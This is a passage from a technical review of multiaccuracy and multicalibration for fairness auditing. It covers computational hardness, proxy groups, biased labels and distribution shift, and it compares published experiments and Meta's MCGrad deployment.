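If the group makes up 20 percent of applicants and the lender accepts 80 percent of the group's members, the guesses are right 62 percent of the time. (If the group's rate is lower than average, the opposite guesses work.) A group with a large disparity therefore gives a rule that predicts the decisions better than a coin flip, and the reverse is also true.

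This gives a reduction in each direction:

- **From learning to auditing.** Train a weak agnostic learner to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. If it returns a rule that beats a coin flip, then the people the rule selects, or everyone else, are a group with a disparity.
- **From auditing to learning.** Take any learning problem in which half of the labels are positive, and treat the labels as if they were a classifier's decisions. If an auditor returns a group with a disparity, membership of that group predicts the labels better than a coin flip.

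Kearns and colleagues prove both directions for statistical parity, with a small loss in the constants. They extend the result to false positive rates by applying the same argument only to people whose true label is negative. The result for false negative rates follows by symmetry.

The second reduction implies that auditing is hard in the worst case, because agnostic learning is, even for simple classes such as half-spaces (groups of people for whom a weighted sum of features exceeds a cut-off) and combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit these classes for every possible population in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

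Worst-case hardness means that no fast auditor can be guaranteed to work on all data, though a particular data set may still be easy to audit. The lack of a guarantee matters more when a classifier passes the audit than when it fails. If the auditor returns a group, anyone can check that group on new cases. If it returns nothing, there may be no such group, or the search may have missed it.

Kearns and colleagues reply that heuristics such as boosting, logistic regression and neural networks often learn accurate classifiers in practice, even from classes that are hard to learn in the worst case. Their equivalence holds for each population separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on one data set also solves the auditing problem there. Hsu and colleagues object that the linear regressions researchers have used as auditors offer no guarantee even in principle. They add that software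 for exact optimisation is not a safe substitute, because some of the shortcuts that make it fast can also make it wrongly report that no unfair group exists.

Hsu and colleagues looked for a guarantee by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful audit for half-spaces with any cut-off, if Learning With Errors, the cryptographic problem of telling slightly noisy equations from pure noise, is hard. This remains true when the auditor only has to detect whether an unfair group exists, without identifying it.

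They did succeed for half-spaces whose cut-off is the average, so that each group contains half of the population. Their algorithm finds the largest disparity to within any fixed error in polynomial time, but the time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks. Other researchers have developed tests for whether the data fit the assumption closely enough. If the data pass those tests and the audit finds nothing, the result is a certificate for these groups.

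*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that if Learning With Errors is hard, no such algorithm can keep its error below 1/(log d)^(½+c) in polynomial time, where d is the number of features and c is any constant above zero.

In one hard case, the classifier computes a secret weighted sum of each person's features and alternately accepts and rejects people in narrow bands along it. Suppose each band is a twentieth of a standard deviation wide. Above the average sum, the accepted band in each pair is closer to the centre, where there are slightly more people, so the acceptance rate is about 51 percent. Below the average, it is about 49 percent. The decisions look like coin flips to an auditor who doesn't know the weights, and a fast general method for finding such disparities would also solve Learning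 With Errors.

This disparity is small. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the number of features, but it does not show that an audit with 50 features is infeasible.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a matching equivalence for multicalibration. A fast weak agnostic learner for the audit class gives a fast multicalibration algorithm. A fast multicalibration algorithm also gives a fast weak agnostic learner, because if some function in the class is correlated with the labels, the scores of a multicalibrated predictor must be correlated with that function too. Under cryptographic assumptions, the running time in the general case must therefore be at least |C|^t for some constant t > 0, where |C| is the number of groups. If t were ½, 2⁶⁰ groups would require about a billion steps.

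### Features that do not reveal the group

If the features contain no information about a group, neither a richer audit class nor a better search helps. If they contain some information, the auditor can use a proxy for the group. The bound from Bharti and colleagues described earlier limits the violation on the true group to the violation on the proxy group plus an allowance for the proxy's errors.

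The same bound holds for multicalibration. It is tight, since the true violation equals it in some populations. Correcting the predictor on the proxy groups lowers the bound if it makes the calibration error on those groups small enough without raising the predictor's mean squared error. The correction can't reduce the proxy's own errors.

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on about 200,000 census records from California and 127,118 chest X-rays. They removed race, sex or both from the predictor's data and trained proxies to predict the groups. The table shows the largest multicalibration error possible under the bound for any true group. The predictor was a decision tree in all three cases.

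| Task | Missing attribute | Bound before correction | Bound after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Predict public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Detect fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

In the insurance task, one feature recorded whether a person had given birth in the past year, which helped the proxy predict sex. In the X-ray task, the proxies predicted both race and sex from the images.

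Much of what remains after correction probably comes from the proxies. In the income task, the proxy for white women misclassified 12.2 percent of people. If the predictor's mean squared error was at least that large, that error rate alone adds 0.122 to the bound for that group. Two other X-ray models have the same limit. Their errors on the proxy groups were only about 0.03, but their bounds were 0.11 and 0.12, and further correction would barely have lowered the bounds.

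A low error rate can also make a proxy for a small group look better than it is. The income proxy for Black women was wrong about only 2.7 percent of people. But if a group makes up 3 percent of the population, a proxy that assigns nobody to it is wrong about only 3 percent of people. The empty proxy group has no violation, so the bound is at most 0.03. That is also the largest violation a group of this size can have, so the certificate doesn't rule out any possible violation.

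### Labels that share the predictor's error

Suppose a hospital predicts which patients have a disease. One group makes up 10 percent of patients, and 40 percent of its members have the disease, but doctors diagnose only half of those cases. The hospital's records therefore show a rate of 20 percent for the group. A predictor trained on these records gives everyone in the group a score of 0.2.

Among 100 members of the group, 20 have a recorded positive label and a residual of −0.8, and 80 have a recorded negative label and a residual of +0.2. The residuals sum to −16 + 16 = 0, so the audit finds no bias, although the scores are 20 points too low.

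The audit would also reject a correct predictor. If every member scored 0.4, the measured bias would be +0.2 and the violation 0.02. At a tolerance of 0.01, the predictor would fail and the loop would push its scores down towards the faulty records. In general, if doctors miss some positive cases in a group,

measured bias = true bias + share of the group whose positive label is missing

More records from the same hospital do not help, because they have the same fault. An audit depends only on how the features, scores and recorded labels vary together, and that relationship can look the same whether the labels are right or wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. They deal only with discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data, and call unfair data the most important problem that multicalibration does not address.

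Detecting such an error takes outside information about how the labels arose. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to use such information when ordinary labels are not available. In one setting, the auditor has a sample of confirmed positive cases and a separate sample of people whose labels are unknown. Let π be the share of positives in the whole population. For any function c in the audit class,

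E[ c(x) · (y(x) − f(x)) ] = π · (average of c(x) among positives) − (average of c(x)·f(x) among everyone)

The user doesn't need negative labels but has to know π. Suppose that 20 percent of the hospital's other patients have the disease, so that π is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.22. The group then accounts for 18.2 percent of all patients with the disease. If c is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, the first term is 0.22 × 0.182 = 0.04 and the second is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The difference is 0.02. Dividing it by the group's 10 percent share gives 0.2, so the group's scores are 20 points too low.

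This works only if the confirmed cases are a random sample of all positives. Suppose they come from the hospital's own records instead, and doctors diagnose every case outside the group. The group then makes up only 10 percent of the confirmed cases. The first term falls to 0.022, and the scores appear to be only 2 points too low. The method can handle missing labels, but not when they are missing more often in one group.

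Futami and Ishida also cover a case with no individual labels, where the auditor has two unlabelled samples with different, known shares of positives. For example, 60 percent of patients at one clinic might have the disease and 20 percent at another. If positive patients are alike at both clinics, and negative patients are too, the auditor can compare the two samples to learn how positives differ from negatives. This method also applies the same correction to everyone, so it cannot adjust for a disease rate that is wrong for only one group.

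In tests on real data, estimates from weak labels could closely follow those from correct labels. Weak labels also sometimes improved the calibration of predictors trained on correct ones. These results support the method where its assumptions hold, but a hospital with selective diagnosis would still need cases from a source that doesn't miss members of the group, such as a screening programme.

### An audit set from a different population

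A lender might audit a predictor in one region and use it in another. Suppose 10 percent of borrowers in the first region are under thirty. The predictor's bias is −0.18 for them and +0.02 for everyone else, so it is unbiased overall. If half of the borrowers in the second region are under thirty, the average bias there is 0.5 × (−0.18) + 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.08.

An audit in the first region can limit this error in advance. Let r(x) be how many times more common people like x are in the new population than in the old one. Here r is 5 for people under thirty and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for everyone else. If people with the same features have the same chance of repaying in both regions, then

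average bias in the new population = E[ r(x) · (f(x) − y(x)) ] in the old population

The right-hand side has the same form as a violation. The largest value of r is 5, so r/5 lies between 0 and 1. If the audit class contains r/5 and its negative, a multiaccurate predictor has an average bias of at most 5α in the new region. At α = 0.01, the predictor in the example would have failed its first audit, with a violation of 0.08/5 = 0.016.

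The lender does not need to know r, or even which region comes next, as long as the class is rich enough to contain the right function. Kim and co-authors called this property universal adaptability in a 2022 paper. Ye and Li extend the theory and find that success depends on how well the functions reachable by the boosting loop represent r. Limiting the bias on one group in the new region also requires the class to represent r multiplied by membership of that group.

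The guarantee does not apply if the relation between features and outcomes changes, for example if a recession makes borrowers with the same features less likely to repay. It also does not cover people who are absent from the audit set. As O'Neill and Costello note, a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. An audit of past borrowers may therefore include nobody like the applicants the lender has always turned down.

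### When corrupted data affects other groups

Faulty training data about one group can also change the scores of others. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, illustrate this with a learner that gives everyone the same label, whichever is more common in its training data. If 501 of 1,000 labels are positive, it classifies everyone as positive. If someone then changes two of the positive labels to negative, it classifies everyone as negative, including groups whose own data did not change.

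Hu and colleagues call a learning algorithm multigroup robust if faults in the data can affect each group only as much as they change that group's own data. More precisely, the change in a group's average score, multiplied by the group's share of the population, must not exceed the combined effect of changed labels and added or deleted cases within the group, plus a small error.

Multiaccuracy provides this protection if the faulty data are a random sample from a distorted population. A multiaccurate predictor's average score on a group must be close to the group's average label in the population the data came from. If the distortion does not affect a group, its average label is the same in the clean and distorted populations, so predictors trained on data from either must have average scores close to that label. These average scores, again multiplied by the group's share, can therefore differ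 by at most twice the tolerance.

The argument fails if someone inspects the sample and alters individual records, because the altered data is no longer a random sample of any population. For this case, Hu and colleagues developed a modified algorithm that corrects an existing predictor's scores. They also prove that any multigroup robust algorithm must be multiaccurate unless it is trivial, such as one that ignores its data and always returns the same scores.

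An appendix to *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) describes tests on census data in which negative income labels were changed to positive for white women. As more labels were changed, the bias of an ordinary logistic regression grew, while the bias of the paper's corrected predictor stayed low. Damage to other groups was significant for logistic regression but not for a neural network or a nearest-neighbour model.

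Multigroup robustness protects groups whose own data are sound, but it doesn't help the hospital's under-diagnosed patients, because the errors are in their own labels. Missing diagnoses lower the group's recorded disease rate by 20 points, and a multigroup robust algorithm may lower the group's average score by the same amount.

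## What experiments and deployments show

Kim and colleagues tested Multiaccuracy Boost on four tasks in 2018. In each task, the error rate of the worst-served group fell, although the auditor did not have the attributes that defined the groups. Later studies with more data sets and other starting models had more mixed results.

### Gender classification on two collections of faces

For the first two tasks, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on CelebA to classify faces as female or male. It classified 98.4 percent of CelebA's test images correctly. On 6,880 photographs from LFW+a, which has a similar mix of people, it misclassified 23.1 percent of the women and 0.7 percent of the men.

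The audit used a ridge regression on the autoencoder's summary of each photograph, and the loop stopped after seven rounds. For comparison, the network's last two layers were retrained on the audit set. This worked best of the retraining methods tried, but it requires full access to the model. The table shows the percentage of faces misclassified.

| Group in LFW+a | Share of faces | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
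|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 5.4 | 4.1 (see below) | 3.8 |
| Women | 21.0 | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Men | 79.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Black women | 2.1 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Black men | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Other women | 18.8 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Other men | 76.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The preprint swaps the shares of black men and other women, giving them as 18.8 and 2.7 percent respectively. With those figures, women would make up 4.8 percent of the faces instead of 21 percent, so the table above corrects them. The 4.1 percent error rate for everyone should probably be about 4.9, as noted earlier, which would mean the overall error rate fell by half a percentage point rather than 1.3 points.

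The second collection was the photographs of parliamentarians from *Gender Shades*, which are much more balanced by gender and skin type than CelebA. The audit set had 855 photographs and the test set 415. The loop stopped after five rounds.

| Group of parliamentarians | Share of faces | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Women | 44.6 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
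| Men | 55.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.4 | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

For darker-skinned women, these rates correspond to 35 mistakes among about 88 people before the correction and 11 after it. With so few people, the corrected error rate could plausibly be from 7 to 21 percent, but even 21 percent is far below the original 39.8 percent.

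### Higher error rates for men

Men did worse after the correction in both collections. In LFW+a, the rates correspond to about 170 fewer mistakes on women and 136 more on men, so the added mistakes on men offset most of the gain for women. The result was much better for the parliamentarians, with about 28 fewer mistakes on women and three more on men.

The rise in LFW+a does not contradict the "do no harm" theorem, which allows a group's error rate to triple, to 2.1 percent for men, plus a margin that depends on the tolerance. But the rise is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the method "does not harm the populations that are already classified well". They left LFW+a out of the shorter version of the paper they published in 2019, which reports results only for the parliamentarians' faces.

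Gender is both the group and the label in this task, which may be part of the explanation. The network can misclassify a woman only as a man, so a high error rate for women and a low one for men means its scores lean towards "man". A different cut-off would reduce errors for women and increase them for men without any search for subgroups. The LFW+a results look partly like such a shift, since errors fell by half or more for both groups of women and rose for both groups of men. Comparing these results with those from a single new cut-off would show how much the auditor's search added.

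### Correction or retraining

Retraining matched the loop on women in LFW+a and made about 70 fewer mistakes on men. The loop did slightly better on black women, making about 12 mistakes while retraining made about 17.

Retraining made 9 mistakes on the parliamentarians, including 6 on darker-skinned women. The loop made 16 mistakes, including 11 on darker-skinned women. That difference is too small to be sure which method is better for darker-skinned women, but retraining did at least as well as the loop in every group in the table.

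When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer and fewer labelled photographs in the audit set, the loop began to outperform retraining, both overall and in the groups with the highest initial error rates. A simple auditor has fewer parameters to fit than two layers of a neural network, so it needs less data. Retraining is therefore the better first choice for a developer who controls the model and has several hundred suitable labels. The loop is more useful to a client who has few labels or can only submit cases and read the scores.

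### Income and a simulated disease

The third task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using US census records for 45,222 people. Kim and colleagues removed race and gender from the data and trained a neural network on 27,145 people. They audited it with depth-five decision trees on another 3,017 people and tested it on the remaining 15,060. The loop stopped after 50 rounds.

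The disease task used 60 health measurements from 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large collection of medical records and samples. The disease was artificial. Kim and colleagues generated the labels with a different polynomial formula for each of four groups defined by age and gender, then hid both attributes. They trained a neural network on 32,000 people and again used decision trees to audit it with 4,000 others.

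The baseline in both tasks was a separate neural network for each group, trained on the audit set. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Task | Group | Share of people | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Everyone | 100 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| Income | Black women | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Income | Black men | 4.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 15.3 |
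| Income | White women | 27.4 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Income | White men | 62.9 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 25.3 |
| Disease | Everyone | 100 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| Disease | Older women | 15.0 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Disease | Older men | 19.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Disease | Younger women | 24.6 | 24.9 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| Disease | Younger men | 40.7 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 11.3 |

(The preprint also swaps two shares for the income task, giving 90.3 percent for black people and 9.7 percent for white people. Kim and colleagues corrected this in the published version.)

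Error rates fell in every group in both tasks, which supports the claim that correction can reduce errors in one group without increasing them in another. But the income results provide little evidence about minorities. White men, the largest group, account for well over four fifths of the improvement, while black women saw about two fewer mistakes among roughly 720 people.

The disease task is closer to the problem the method is meant to solve. Older women were the smallest group and had by far the highest error rate, even though their labels followed the simplest formula. The auditor found much of the error without age or gender as inputs, presumably because the other measurements partly reveal both.

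The separate networks are a weak baseline because the network for black women was trained on only about 145 people, while Multiaccuracy Boost started from a model already trained on 27,145. Retraining the original network on all the labelled data would be a fairer comparison.

Kim and colleagues also concede that poor training of the original models may explain some of the gains. We would expect an improvement for every group, including the largest, if the original network had missed patterns that a few dozen small trees could find. They think other causes matter too and suggest studying how a network overfits in different subgroups during training.

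### How much is left to correct in a well-trained model

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, studied how often correction helps across many models. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image data sets. For each data set they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60", each with more than 0.5 percent of the cases.

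Researchers tested the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family of algorithms that treats multicalibration as a game between two players. Their main measure was the worst group's calibration error, which is the typical gap between scores and actual rates, smoothed over nearby scores. They compared both with isotonic regression, which remaps everyone's scores in the same way.

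On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups too. The results below are for MEPS, a medical care survey of about 11,000 people.

| Starting model | No correction | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
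| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither algorithm significantly improved the first three models. The original algorithm made a large difference for the other three, which are known for poor calibration.

The original algorithm produces identical results for all six models, including an accuracy of 83.5 percent. The most likely explanation is how Hansen and colleagues divided the data. They tried holding out between 5 and 100 percent of the training data for the correction and kept the setting that worked best on validation data. If the best setting was 100 percent, no data was left to train the starting model, so the algorithm built a predictor from scratch.

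That predictor would not be very useful. About 17 percent of the people in this data set are positive, according to figures from Tax and colleagues, so classifying everyone as negative is right about 83 percent of the time. The uncorrected neural network was right 86.4 percent of the time. A model can therefore have low calibration error in every group even if its scores stay close to each group's average and barely distinguish between the group's members.

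On three other tabular data sets, correcting the well-calibrated models improved the worst group by at most 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a set of US mortgage applications, where the gain was 0.03 to 0.07. For the neural network on HMDA, the worst group did best when 40 percent of the training data went to the correction. Overall accuracy was highest with 10 percent, and about 2 percentage points lower with 40 percent.

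Using the same data for training and correction avoids this choice, but it was usually no better than holding data out. On a dataset of credit card defaults, it often raised the worst group's calibration error by 0.05 to 0.1.

Hansen and colleagues repeated the tests on tabular data with a second list of groups and reached much the same conclusions. They also found that both algorithms need careful tuning and many settings gave no improvement. They recommend trying isotonic regression first, since it is fast and has no settings to tune, and then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

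### Images, text and medical data

Correction helped more on images and text. The original algorithm improved results for the worst group in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression did so in four. The table shows two of the text experiments.

| Task and model | Measure | No correction | Original algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | Worst-group calibration error | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
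| Toxic comments, DistilBERT | Accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | Worst-group calibration error | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | Accuracy | 86.7% | 84.8% | 86.3% |

In the first task, DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic. Hansen and colleagues grouped comments by whether they contain words such as "Muslim" or "Black". If the scores are too low for comments that mention a minority, a website may leave hate speech about that minority online. Isotonic regression gave the best result, although it does not use the groups. Much of the error within groups must therefore have come from a general fault in the scores.

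In the reviews, by contrast, the groups depended on words such as "book" or "tech", and applying one remapping to everyone removed only about a sixth of the worst group's error. The original algorithm removed half but lowered accuracy by almost 2 points.

These experiments are small by current standards. The largest model had 90 million parameters, and Hansen and colleagues averaged the results over only three random splits of the data. They also describe work by Detommaso and colleagues (2024), who used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence scores. To make the standard algorithm practical, Detommaso and colleagues had to add early stopping and divide the scores into ranges more flexibly. They did not report results for protected groups, so their work supports using multicalibration to improve confidence scores in general but does not show that the scores became fairer.

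Correction did not help well-calibrated models on MEPS, a medical survey. It did help on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images used to detect the spread of cancer. There it lowered the worst-group calibration error of a vision transformer, a neural network for images, from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. Camelyon17 is much larger than MEPS, and Hansen and colleagues found that the algorithms work best with plenty of data.

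Researchers have also applied multicalibration to specific medical predictions. Hansen and colleagues cite a Covid-19 mortality model by Barda and colleagues (2020), a 2021 study in which Barda's team corrected prediction models for subpopulations, and work on hospital admission risk by La Cava and colleagues (2023). Hansen's team points out that such studies usually cover only one or two data sets, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to other hospitals and models.

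Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that a system for selecting patients for extra care was calibrated differently for different racial groups. If a hospital offers extra care to everyone above a fixed score, this difference can give equally sick patients unequal access, which is a good reason to check medical scores by group.

### MCGrad at Meta

The largest reported deployment is at Meta. Tax and colleagues say that hundreds of the company's models use MCGrad, their algorithm based on repeated gradient boosting, and that it produces more than a million corrected predictions per second.

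Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on two of Meta's platforms for training models. One of them, Looper, runs a new version of a model alongside the existing one on live traffic, and switches to the new version only if it does significantly better. They ran this test on 27 models. The existing versions were all gradient-boosted trees with Platt scaling, a standard calibration method that rescales and shifts the log-odds of all scores in the same way. The MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 of the 27 tests and replaced the existing version.

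They measured how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones with PRAUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Exact figures were still available for four of the models:

| Model | PRAUC with Platt scaling | PRAUC with MCGrad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.657 | +24% |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.243 | +33% |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.230 | +6% |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.635 | +1% |

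Better calibration alone can't explain these gains. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not normally change the PRAUC. MCGrad must have reordered people using information that the original trees had not captured. The test does not show whether further ordinary training would have captured it too.

On the second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated 120 models in one period and 65 in another, each with and without MCGrad. MCGrad lowered the cross-entropy loss for 89 percent of the models in the first period and 80 percent in the second. The next table shows the spread of the results. The first period is before the slash and the second is after it. Each column ranks the models separately. Lower is better for the loss and the calibration error.

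| Position among the models | Change in loss | Change in PRAUC | Change in overall calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth begins at | −26.5% / −16.3% | +3.6% / +6.3% | −94% / −91% |
| Median | −1.4% / −0.9% | +0.3% / +0.1% | −54% / −58% |
| Bottom tenth begins at | +0.0% / +1.8% | −2.1% / −4.9% | +8% / +26% |

The typical model became much better calibrated but hardly better at ranking, so the large PRAUC gains on Looper were not typical of this platform.

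Some models got worse, even though MCGrad keeps the original scores if the first round raises the loss on validation data. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these models and traced most of the failures to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data that clearly came from different populations, or weighting the examples in the training data but not in the test data. The safeguard protects only against errors that show up in the validation data, and Tax and colleagues warn that it may fail if the population changes later.

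These production results show that the correction is fast and usually improves a model, which explains why a company would use it. They each measure performance across all users together, so they don't show how much errors fell for any particular group.

Tax and colleagues also learned that few engineers were willing to tune settings or give up any predictive performance. The team therefore tested settings on 35 internal data sets and chose defaults only from those that did not reduce performance on any of them. Speed also mattered, and with 1,000 groups to protect, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 1,300 for the method of Jin and colleagues and 5,000 for the original multicalibration algorithm.

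### Why the studies disagree

Tax and colleagues write that their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on whether isotonic regression can compete with multicalibration and whether multicalibration reduces accuracy. Their evidence on groups comes from 11 public data sets, all with logistic regression as the starting model. They used the listed groups from Hansen and colleagues' study, plus a much larger collection that they generated by combining features. The table shows the average reduction in the worst group's error.

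| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues | 12% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The two studies partly agree about the original algorithm. Tax and colleagues found that it increased error in the worst of the generated groups on four data sets and lowered the PRAUC by 5 percent on average. Hansen and colleagues did not test MCGrad, so their finding that correction can reduce accuracy applies to older methods. MCGrad also avoids the repeated rounding of scores that Globus-Harris and Livni Navon describe as an obstacle for such methods.

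The amount of data explains more of the disagreement. Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular data set had about 200,000 people, while Tax and colleagues used sets of up to 3.2 million. MCGrad also achieved little on the smaller sets, where its reduction on the generated groups was 3 percent for MEPS and 4 percent for the credit card data. The 93 percent reduction came from one of the two largest sets. Similarly, when Haimovich and colleagues started from random forests, small data sets supported only one or two useful rounds.

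The studies also use different measures. Hansen and colleagues report the size of the calibration error. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by its standard error to measure how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. Suppose the scores in a group are around 0.3 and all 2 percentage points too high. With 1,000 people in the group, the second measure is about 1.4, which is no more than a perfectly calibrated predictor would typically get by chance. With 100,000 people, it is about 14. Removing nine tenths of the error in the larger group would lower the second measure by 90 percent, from about 14 to 1.4, but would reduce the size of the calibration error by only 0.018, from 0.02 to 0.002.

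Even within a single study, the conclusions can depend on the measure. When Hansen and colleagues measured error by dividing the scores into ten bins, the game-based algorithm reduced the worst-group error of the decision tree on MEPS from 0.261 to 0.156. With their smoothed measure, the same correction reduced it only from 0.166 to 0.155. The two measures nearly always agreed on data sets with more than 100,000 cases.

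Long and colleagues measured the remaining errors with functions from their own kernel class, so the choice of measure also affects the earlier comparison that favoured their one-step correction over repeated boosting. Repetition clearly mattered for MCGrad, because the worst group's error more than doubled on six of the 11 data sets when Tax and colleagues limited the method to one round.

A logistic regression leaves a lot for trees to correct, because it cannot represent curves or combinations of features unless someone adds them. This probably explains part of MCGrad's average 10 percent improvement in loss on the public data. It can't be the whole explanation, since the models on Looper were already made of trees and most of them still improved.
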